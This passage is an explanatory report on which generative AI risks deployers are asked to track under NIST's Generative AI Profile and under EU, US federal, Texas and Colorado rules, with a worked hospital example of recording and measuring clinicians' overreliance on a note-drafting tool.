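# What generative AI risk frameworks ask deployers to track, and how to check that human intervention works

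## What deployers, risk frameworks and overreliance are

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and other content. Most organisations that use them on patients, customers or benefit claimants did not build them. Much of what can go wrong depends on these organisations' choices about which tasks to give the system, who checks its output and who can switch it off. Governments and standards bodies have therefore written frameworks, some of them law and some voluntary advice, that ask these organisations to track the risks.

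A *deployer* is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. A *provider* develops the system or model, or places it on the market under its own name. For example, a hospital might license a general chat tool to draft clinical notes. A doctor enters the findings of a consultation, corrects the tool's draft, and signs it into the patient's record. The company that sells the tool is the provider. The hospital is the deployer because it chose to use the tool for this purpose and with these patients. The doctors are users who work under the hospital's authority.

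Neither the provider nor the hospital can see the whole system. The provider can test the model on thousands of cases but doesn't know how long a doctor on a night shift spends reading a draft. The hospital could find that out, but it cannot inspect the data the model was trained on. If the hospital trains the model further on its own old notes, it takes over part of the developer's work and some of the checks that go with it.

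### The NIST framework and its Generative AI Profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function contains numbered subcategories, each describing an outcome the organisation should achieve.

Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities. Under Govern 1.6, for instance, the hospital would have a working inventory of its AI systems. Map covers context. Map 1.1 calls for a documented understanding of what the system is for, who will use it and in what setting. Measure covers testing and evaluation. Measure 2.6 includes regular safety evaluation and evidence that the remaining risk stays within the organisation's *risk tolerance*, the level of risk it has decided in advance to accept. Manage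 covers acting on the results. Manage 2.4 includes having both the means and named people to disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. In this framework, risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be.

All of this applies to any kind of AI, from a credit score to a chatbot. NIST writes "profiles" to adapt it to particular technologies or settings. In July 2024 it published the one for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which shares the framework's main title and is usually called "the Profile". The July 2024 text is still used as a reference, for example in the 27 March 2026 edition of the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), a table that matches a catalogue of security controls to outside standards.

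NIST lists twelve risks in the Profile that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

- CBRN Information or Capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false content in a confident tone, which most people call hallucination.
- Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, including encouragement to self-harm or crime.
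- Data Privacy: leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data.
- Environmental Impacts, mainly from the computing that training and use require.
- Harmful Bias or Homogenization: worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
- Human-AI Configuration: what goes wrong between a person and the system.
- Information Integrity: content that blurs fact and fiction, up to large disinformation campaigns.
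- Information Security: AI that helps attackers, and attacks on the AI itself.
- Intellectual Property: copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets, plagiarism.
- Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content, above all synthetic child abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent.
- Value Chain and Component Integration: outside data, models or software that nobody can trace or has properly vetted.

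NIST limited the list to risks that had some empirical evidence behind them in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. For the hospital, confabulation, privacy, bias and Human-AI Configuration are everyday concerns, while weapons information rarely comes up.

After the risks, NIST lists 212 suggested actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each action has an ID and one or more tags that link it to the twelve risks. A line below each table lists "AI Actor Tasks", the kinds of work to which that subcategory is relevant. An AI actor is anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including developers and deployers. NIST cautions that not every action suits every actor, and leaves each organisation to work out which ones apply to its own use.

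For example, in the action ID MS-2.7-008, "MS" stands for Measure, 2.7 is the subcategory on security and resilience, and 008 means it is the eighth action in that subcategory's table. The full action is "Verify fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls." Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new material. The action's tags are Information Integrity, Information Security, and Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content. Its task line includes AI Deployment, and also Operation and Monitoring.

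Whether the action applies to the hospital depends on who fine-tunes the model. The task line includes AI deployment, which the hospital does, but that line belongs to the whole subcategory, and NIST notes that a listed task need not fit every action above it. If the hospital uses the tool as it comes, the provider is responsible for the check, and it makes sense for the hospital to record that and ask for the provider's results. (Another action, GV-6.1-006, recommends contract clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes.) If the hospital's IT department has trained the model on ten years of old notes, the hospital must do the check itself.

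Whether an organisation builds AI is therefore a poor guide to which actions apply to it. Under MG-3.1-003, for example, an organisation should reassess the risks when it uses an outside model for a purpose that the initial testing did not cover. A general chat tool used in a clinic may well be such a case, even if the hospital has never modified the model.

### Human-AI Configuration, overreliance and misuse

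Human-AI Configuration, one of NIST's twelve risks, covers arrangements or interactions in which a person comes to relate to the system in the wrong way. People may treat the system as if it were human, or become emotionally entangled with it, which may harm them psychologically. Experts may be averse to it without good reason, and so deprive themselves or others of a useful tool. People may also over-rely on it.

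Overreliance is awkward to manage because reducing it can increase aversion. A hospital that frightens its doctors with stories of invented diagnoses may find that they rewrite every draft from scratch, including the correct ones. That is fairly safe, but the hospital then gets no benefit from the tool. Any measure of how people use AI output therefore has to count both the wrong drafts they accept and the correct ones they discard.

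*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, or that should have been checked, because one trusts the system too much. A doctor who signs an AI draft without reading it has over-relied even if the draft is correct, because she would not have caught a mistake. Counting errors in the final record won't reveal her overreliance until the tool makes a mistake.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system over one's own judgment or other evidence. NIST treats overreliance as an example of it, and the two often occur together, but they are worth distinguishing. Suppose a patient has told the doctor about a penicillin allergy, the draft reads "no known allergies", and the doctor decides that she must have misheard. That is automation bias, because she deferred to the draft despite contrary evidence. If she signs the same draft unread because the last two hundred were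 fine, she has over-relied without weighing the draft against anything. Training her to trust her own judgment might help in the first situation but would do little in the second, where she never formed a judgment.

The two hundred good drafts can themselves encourage overreliance. NIST says people may come to over-rely on generative AI partly because it grows more reliable over time, and may also rate its content above content from other sources without justification. Confabulation makes this worse because a language model can give plausible steps or citations for a wrong answer, so the material a careful reader would use to check the answer adds to the false confidence. In NIST's example, a confabulated summary of patient information could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Such harm requires two separate events, the model's error and the doctor's acceptance of it.

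*Misuse* means using a system for a harmful, illegal or forbidden purpose, or for one that nobody assessed it for. A clerk who has the tool invent consultations for billing misuses it. So does a well-meaning nurse who asks it for a drug dose, if the hospital assessed the tool only for drafting notes. Both are misuse however carefully the person checks the output. Overreliance means checking the output too little, which can happen even when the purpose is permitted. A nurse who asks for the dose and then gives it without looking it up does both.

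Misuse tends to show in what people type into the system, and a deployer can forbid it, block it or search for it. Overreliance shows later, in what people do or fail to do with the answer, while the request itself looks proper. A deployer could easily write a rule against overreliance but would find it nearly impossible to enforce, since a doctor's signature looks the same whether or not the doctor read the note.

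A footnote in NIST's Profile blurs this distinction. It offers an optional grouping of the twelve risks that places Human-AI Configuration under misuse by humans, "or malicious use". A hospital that adopted this grouping would put tired, trusting doctors in the same category as people who intend harm, and would probably assign the problem to its security team.

### A named risk without an action of its own

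The Profile names overreliance as a risk, but none of its actions addresses that risk by name. The word appears twice in the action tables, counting variant spellings. GV-6.2-001 concerns over-reliance on third-party data, which could leave an organisation without a fallback if a supplier fails. MP-1.1-003 concerns over-reliance on quantitative metrics by the people who plan risk measurement. Neither concerns a user who believes a wrong answer. The term "automation bias" does not appear in the tables.

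NIST's actions do not name overreliance, although 58 of the 212 carry the tag for the wider risk, Human-AI Configuration. Those 58 cover matters such as incident response teams, user feedback, instructions to users and the make-up of test panels. NIST does name the other failures. MS-2.5-004 has organisations track human images and mentions of human feelings in an interface. GV-1.7-002 makes users' emotional entanglement a factor in the decision to retire a system. GV-1.3-001, on sorting systems into risk tiers, lists psychological effects on people, such as anthropomorphism, aversion to algorithms and emotional entanglement.

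A word search can miss actions that cover the matter in other words, and a few come close to doing so. The best candidate is MP-3.4-005, which recommends continual tracking of the outcomes of "human-GAI configurations" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). A hospital could reasonably read that as a reason to find out how many wrong drafts its doctors sign, or just as reasonably as a reason to record time saved. MS-3.3-002 suggests studying how end users perceive and may act on AI content, together with the labels that show where it came from. MS-4.2-004 has organisations document when people override the system, which is very close to the data needed. But the stated reason is to learn whether the overrides relate to content provenance, meaning the content's origin and history, and the action's only tag is Information Integrity. A log of overrides would also omit the errors that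 people let through.

So a deployer could carry out all 212 actions and still not know whether its staff over-rely on the tool. The 2023 framework and its companion Playbook still apply alongside the Profile, and NIST encourages organisations to use them, so the gap in the Profile may not extend to NIST's other publications. But a deployer of generative AI would look at the Profile first.

The most likely explanation is that the public working group that informed the document concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST says that the actions mainly address those four topics and that later revisions may add more. How people behave with a system in daily use doesn't fit well under any of them, which would also explain the odd references to provenance in actions about users and overrides.

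The gap already existed in the public draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for generative AI, which the agency released in April and withdrew when it published the final text in July. Like the final text, the draft named automation bias and over-reliance in its definition of Human-AI Configuration. Its action tables were longer, at about fifty pages against about thirty-five, but they too applied the word over-reliance only to metrics and to dependence on third parties. The wording on third parties was slightly broader, "third party data or GAI systems", but the purpose was again to identify fallbacks. The draft definition also counted abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing as part of Human-AI Configuration. NIST removed these from the final text, and the optional footnote may be a remnant of that older view.

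Some of what NIST cut between April and July concerned human review. The April draft listed human review of outputs among the factors for setting a system's risk tier. In separate actions, it proposed human review to catch what automated processes miss, with a check that reviewers were trained in the system's possible biases, and verification that an organisation could limit, pause, update or terminate a system quickly. The final July version keeps weaker versions of these provisions, with human moderation "where appropriate" and protocols for deactivating a system when necessary. But NIST broadened the action on tracking human-AI outcomes by dropping the draft's focus on provenance.

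NIST dropped one warning without replacing it. In April it had written that when organisations reorganise around generative AI, they may lose track of which content and decisions come from the system, and that institutional checks may weaken as a result. For example, a hospital pleased with its drafting tool might cut the time it gives doctors to read the drafts.

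## Which duties are voluntary and which are binding

NIST cannot punish a hospital for ignoring the Profile. The hospital may still have to do much of what the Profile suggests, because others can make those suggestions binding. A legislature can write them into a statute, and a government can order its own agencies to follow them. A law can also leave a framework voluntary but give organisations that complied with it a legal defence. A company that supplies a model can make human review a condition of using it.

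Each route applies to different deployers. Several of the strictest rules do not cover the hospital's note-drafting tool, even though a wrong note can harm a patient.

### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to deployers based in the EU, and to those based elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the EU. Most of deployers' duties are in Article 26, which covers only *high-risk* systems. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and make sure that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help to make, decisions about them. Article 26 has further rules on monitoring,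 logs and incidents, and Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out an impact assessment.

A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess before sale, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and the sorting of emergency patients. A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

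The drafting tool is probably not high-risk on either ground. Annex III does not list writing up consultations, and the tool would be a medical device only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Article 26 would then not apply, even if doctors often signed wrong drafts, but data protection law and medical liability still would apply.

### When a general chat tool becomes high-risk

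Whether a general chat tool is high-risk depends first on what the provider intends it for. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Act's definition of "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that advertises a chat tool for screening job applicants is therefore selling a high-risk system, but one that advertises the same model for general office work is not. An employer that buys the screening tool is a deployer under Article 26.

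Suppose the hospital has bought the office version, and its personnel department uses it to rank applicants for nursing posts. Recruitment is in Annex III, and scoring people on how well they would do a job is profiling, so the exception does not apply. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The hospital would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements) for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

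Article 25 requires the original provider to provide information and technical access unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers of general tools have good reason to include this restriction.

A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Both rules apply only to systems that are already high-risk, so fine-tuning the drafting tool on old notes would not by itself make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system.

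It is less clear how much use it takes to change a system's purpose. A personnel department that builds the ranking into its hiring procedure has surely changed it, but a clerk who pastes in six CVs one afternoon may not have, even though the consequences for the applicants could be the same.

### The delay to December 2027

Articles 26 and 27, and the rules on Annex III systems generally, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product law.

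The official reason for the delay is that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance, and many national authorities were not in place. The European Union concluded that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than the benefit justified.

That is a good argument for providers, who can hardly certify a system against an unfinished standard, but a weaker one for deployers. An employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a ranking tool, or to pick a competent person to oversee it. Deployers depend on providers for instructions and the oversight features that Article 14 requires, so lawmakers could not have separated the two sets of duties completely. But they could have kept the duties to inform workers and applicants on the original timetable. Instead, applicants must wait another sixteen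 months for their right under Article 26 to know that an employer used such a tool to help judge them.

A grace period extends the delay for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. This also covers later copies of the same model. An employer could buy a ranking tool in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26 if the first copy went on sale before December 2027 and the design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The grace period may be short for generative AI because providers often replace the underlying models, but that depends on which replacements count as significant design changes.

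Deployers should eventually get official guidance on Article 26, because the July regulation added it to the provisions on which the European Commission, the EU's executive, must issue guidelines. The Commission had not yet issued them at that point. The regulation set no deadline for them, though it set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law.

### What already applies in the EU, and the fines

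Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to all deployers since 2 February 2025, including those whose systems are not high-risk. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on small organisations. A training course on the drafting tool would probably be enough for the hospital to comply, even if the doctors caught no more errors afterwards.

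The prohibitions in Article 5 also bind every deployer. Two more took effect on 2 December 2026, and they bar deployers from using AI to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not consented.

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt pointed out that the July regulation did not postpone them and that the Commission has published guidelines on meeting them. A deployer must disclose deepfakes and tell people when it exposes them to emotion recognition. It must also label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The labelling duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 itself sets no standard for the review, so a city council that has an official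 skim its AI-written notices could argue that it need not label them.

The maximum fine for a breach of Article 26 or Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a prohibited practice, it is €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The July regulation extended that concession to somewhat larger firms, except for prohibited practices. Each Member State decides how far it will fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face no fine.

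The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 4, and national law determines the penalty. However, if the provider and the deployer belong to the same corporate group and the Commission's AI Office supervises the system, the AI Office can fine the deployer for breaking any applicable provision. Other deployers answer to national authorities.

### US federal agencies

No general federal statute in the United States imposes duties like those in Article 26, but the government has given instructions to its own agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document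 that they had put the practices in place. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

An agency with a high-impact use must do seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model can send it queries and study the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
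3. Monitor the system in use, looking for changes in the system itself and in how people use it.
4. Train, assess and oversee the people who operate it, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight and intervention suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
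7. Give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

The fourth practice comes closest to a check for overreliance. An agency could meet it by testing whether its staff notice wrong outputs, but a quiz at the end of a training course might also meet it.

If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using that AI function. This could hurt a busy benefits office more than a fine would, but there are exceptions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it as far as the law allows. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

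The memorandum binds a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private one. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for diagnosis or treatment is high-impact. That presumption would cover a tool that suggests the diagnosis, but probably not one that writes up what the doctor has already decided. Adding a human reviewer does not take a use out of the high-impact class. By contrast, California's rules for automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business there has a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer catches any errors.

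### The Texas defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, refers to NIST's Profile by name. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, and many commentators say it offers a safe harbour to organisations that follow NIST.

Under section 552.105(e) of the codified law, the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation of this chapter" through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through "an internal review process". Internal review counts only "if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of" the Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

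Law firms have summarised this clause in two ways. Greenberg Traurig lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in its own right, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition of the defence for violations that a company finds through its own review. The second reading fits the text better, because the words "an internal review process" would be redundant if compliance were enough by itself. A company that follows the Profile perfectly but learns of its violation from the attorney general's letter would therefore have no defence under this clause.

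On that reading the Profile adds little, because a company that finds the same violation through testing or a customer complaint is protected even if it has never read the Profile. "Substantially complies" is also hard to define, since not all of the Profile's 212 actions suit every organisation. And because the clause refers to the most recent version, any revision by NIST would change what a Texas company has to do.

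The defence is also of little use against overreliance, because the law does not forbid overreliance. Most of the prohibitions concern intent. Nobody may deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. A hospital whose doctors sign incorrect notes because they trust the AI too much has broken none of these rules. However, if it uses AI in connection with a patient's care, it must tell the patient by the date the care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

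Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the organisation 60 days to fix the violation. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. When investigating a complaint, the attorney general can also ask a deployer to describe its post-deployment monitoring, user safeguards and oversight process. For many deployers, the possibility of such a request may be a better reason to keep good records than the defence is.

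### Colorado after its 2026 changes

In 2024 Colorado passed a much more demanding law, Senate Bill 24-205, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the new law omits the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, it also omits the safe harbour for organisations that followed NIST's framework or a similar international standard. Colorado dropped its link to NIST at about the time the one in Texas took effect.

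The new law applies when a system's output materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person, in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that the law covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

A deployer must give notice that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer must keep records for at least three years.

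Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is unusually specific. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and have enough information about how the system reached its output. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". This last requirement comes close to a legal ban on automation bias, but legislators gave no way to measure it. A reviewer who upholds every decision may be deferring to the system, or the system may have been right every time. The review also comes only after the harm, and only if the affected person asks for it.

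The law largely excludes drafting tools. It excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing. It also excludes uses that summarise information without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. The hospital's tool probably qualifies for one of these exclusions, as long as it only records what the doctor has found. It could stop qualifying if it began to recommend which patients should get a scan.

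The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but that date is not certain. The Colorado Attorney General proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026, set a hearing for 26 October, and must adopt the final rules by 1 January (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). In April, xAI had sued over the 2024 law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new one. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was already suspended, though that may refer only to the 2024 law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date and mentioned no suspension.

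A breach counts as a deceptive trade practice. As in Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it includes a right to cure. The attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber counts human review among the duties with the greatest impact, and it wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Its concern about timing is reasonable, since deployers may see the final rules only days before they must comply.

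### Duties that come from contracts

A deployer can also take on a duty by accepting a provider's terms. OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include medicine, employment, insurance, credit and essential government services. An insurer that uses OpenAI's models to decide claims has therefore agreed to human review, even in a state with no AI law.

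OpenAI can cut off a customer that breaks the rule, which is a serious threat to a business built on its models. But it would have difficulty detecting a breach. A provider may be able to see what its customer sends to the model, but it cannot see whether an employee at the insurer reads the answer before rejecting the claim. The policy also requires human review without defining it, so the customer decides how much time and authority the reviewer gets.

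Usage policies can also affect which public laws apply. Colorado's law exempts chat tools that give consumers information, but only if an acceptable use policy forbids using their output in consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions. In the EU, the personnel department that ranks nurses with an office chat tool might break its contract, become a provider under Article 25 and lose its claim to the original provider's help.

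Contracts can also shift costs between companies, within limits. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado's new law voids any clause that indemnifies a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decision-making. A deployer there cannot make its supplier pay for the deployer's own discrimination.

The table sets the four routes side by side, with two examples of a statute.

| Route | Example | Whom it binds | From when | What follows a breach |
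|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Statute | Colorado SB 26-189 | Organisations whose systems materially influence consequential decisions | 1 January 2027 | Action by the attorney general for a deceptive trade practice, with a right to cure |
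| Government directive | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact uses, except intelligence agencies | April 2026 | The agency must stop using the AI function unless it has a waiver |
| Legal defence | Texas HB 149 | Nobody has to follow the Profile; the law's prohibitions bind anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas | 1 January 2026 | An organisation that did not follow a recognised framework loses one of several defences |
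| Contract | OpenAI's usage policies | Customers who accept the terms | When the customer accepts them | Loss of access to the models |

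## Keeping a record of systems and risks

To keep following these rules, and to show that it has followed them, a deployer needs to know which AI systems its staff use and what could go wrong with each. It keeps this information in a *risk record*, which lists every system and its risks and gives each risk an owner, a measure, a limit and a response. NIST's suggested actions cover most of these parts, though NIST does not set out a single form for the record.

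### Listing the systems

Under GV-1.6-001, an organisation adds its generative AI systems to the inventory it keeps of all its AI. In GV-1.6-003, NIST suggests what to consider for each entry besides the general details:

- the underlying model, its version and its access mode, meaning how the organisation reaches the model (through a website, for example, or as a copy on its own servers)
- known issues, from internal bug reports or from public collections such as the AI Incident Database
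- who oversees the system, and what they are responsible for
- the provenance of the data, such as its source and version
- special considerations for licensed works and for personal or otherwise sensitive data

Model versions are easy to neglect because a provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If the hospital tested its drafting tool in March and the provider changed the model in June, the March results are for a model that the doctors no longer use. The hospital needs to record both dates and have a contract that requires the provider to announce model changes.

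GV-1.6-002 allows exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software, provided the organisation defines them in its policies. Some exemptions are sensible, since otherwise the hospital would have to list every office program with a "rewrite" button. But a doctor can draft a clinical note with the assistant in a word processor as easily as with the official tool. It would be safer to exempt particular uses of the word processor, such as letters to suppliers, than to exempt the whole program.

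An inventory based on purchase records omits the free chatbots that staff open on their own phones, so the hospital has to ask staff what they use. They will answer more honestly if the hospital doesn't punish them for what they disclose.

### Sorting uses into tiers

Few organisations can examine every system with equal care, so they sort systems into risk tiers and give the upper tiers more testing and oversight. In GV-1.3-001, NIST lists nine factors to consider when setting the tiers, including harm to fundamental rights or public safety, untruthful output, possible malicious use, new security vulnerabilities, unequal effects on different groups, and performance that varies over time. NIST does not fix the number of tiers or say how to weigh the factors. Overreliance is not on the list, so the hospital would have to add it.

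Adding up scores is a bad way to choose a system's tier. The drafting tool's low scores for malicious use and obscene content would offset its high score for untruthful output. A hospital that lets the worst factor decide the tier avoids this, though it will end up with more systems in the top tier.

The hospital also needs a separate entry for each use of a tool, even where there is only one licence. The same chat tool might write both the staff newsletter and discharge summaries. If the hospital gives the whole product one tier, it will either apply unnecessary clinical safeguards to the newsletter or leave the discharge summaries without them.

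### Writing down the expected use and the foreseeable misuse

MP-1.1-003 concerns plans for measuring risk. NIST suggests that these plans may cover, among other things, foreseeable misuse, "off-label" use, past incidents, the cognitive biases of the people involved and the expected human-AI configuration. Another action, MP-1.1-004, covers foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. For the drafting tool, the hospital could use the first action to record the case of the nurse who asks for a drug dose, and the second to record that of the clerk who invents consultations for billing.

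The expected human-AI configuration describes what the person is supposed to do. "A clinician reviews the output" is too vague to be useful, because almost any behaviour fits it. A better entry would be "The doctor who saw the patient reads the whole draft the same day, compares it with her own findings, corrects it and signs it." If a colleague signs for her, or she signs a week later, anyone can see that the plan was not followed.

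A precise description also lets the hospital check whether the plan is possible before anyone uses the tool. Suppose that reading a draft properly takes two minutes and a doctor sees thirty patients in a shift. She needs an hour to read their drafts. If the rota gives her twenty minutes, she can properly read only ten of the thirty.

People will also use models in ways the record doesn't list. In MP-4.1-008, NIST recommends a system that warns when staff use a model in a new domain where the earlier assumptions may no longer hold. The hospital can build one only if it has recorded those assumptions.

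### Limits for approval and for switching off

GV-1.3-002 covers the minimum thresholds a system must meet before the organisation approves it, and MG-2.4-004 covers the criteria for deactivating a system in use. NIST gives no numbers for either and ties the deactivation criteria to each organisation's risk tolerance.

It is best to set both limits before seeing any test results. A hospital that has already paid for a tool, and then learns that doctors catch 70% of its errors, may well decide that 70% is enough. The limit for approving a tool should also be stricter than the limit for switching it off. If the two are equal, a small fluctuation will be enough to fail a tool that barely passed, and staff will learn to ignore the limit.

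MG-2.4-002 covers the escalation of incidents that meet the criteria either for one context of use or for the system as a whole, so the hospital could suspend the tool in the emergency department and keep it in the outpatient clinic. Under MG-2.4-001, it would also plan how to tell people why the tool was suspended and what to do instead. The alternative can be hard to carry out. If the hospital has booked more patients per clinic because the tool saves time, doctors who go back to writing their own notes can't see all of them.

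According to MG-1.3-001, the organisation should mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk that exceeds its tolerance. It may accept a risk within its tolerance, but should document the trade-offs and how it reached the decision.

### A full entry for overreliance

The hospital's entry for overreliance on the drafting tool might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Note-drafting tool, March model version, reached through the provider's website; outpatient notes only |
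| Cause | Most drafts are correct, wrong ones read just as fluently, and doctors are short of time |
| Harm | A doctor signs a note with a wrong drug, allergy or finding, and a colleague later relies on it to treat the patient |
| Measure | Catch rate for major errors, with the false override rate beside it |
| Limit | For approval, a catch rate of at least 90% and a false override rate of at most 5%; for switching off, a catch rate below 80% |
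| Owner | The medical director, who can suspend the tool without asking anyone |
| Review date | Every three months, and before any change to the model or to the time allowed for reading |
| Response | Between 80% and 90%: give doctors more reading time and test again within a month. Below 80%: suspend the tool in that clinic and recheck the notes signed since the last successful test |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong drafts that doctors notice and correct. The hospital can estimate it by planting known mistakes (*seeded errors*) in some drafts and removing any that the doctors miss before the drafts reach a patient's record. The *false override rate* is the share of correct drafts that doctors wrongly reject or change. It belongs in the entry because doctors could reach a perfect catch rate by rewriting every draft.

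The 90% limit follows from two other numbers. Suppose the hospital's tests found a major error in one draft in ten, and the hospital is willing to accept one in a hundred signed notes. The required catch rate is then

1 − (tolerated share of signed notes with a major error ÷ share of drafts with a major error) = 1 − (0.01 ÷ 0.10) = 0.90.

At the switch-off limit of 80%, two signed notes in a hundred would contain a major error, which is twice what the hospital tolerates. To stay within the tolerance, doctors would need to catch 80% of major errors if one draft in twenty had one, and 95% if one in five did. So the limit is only valid for the model version named in the entry. The limit also depends on seeded errors being about as hard to notice as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

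The cause of overreliance matters because it determines the response. A hospital that attributes overreliance to ignorance will order more training, which does little for a doctor who knows the tool makes mistakes but has only forty seconds per note.

The overreliance entry also affects others in the record. The hospital's confabulation entry probably lists the doctor's review as the main safeguard against invented findings, and that review fails when doctors rely too much on the model. If the catch rate falls to 75%, the hospital has to reopen the confabulation entry too, even if the model makes no more errors than before.

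### Risks without a metric

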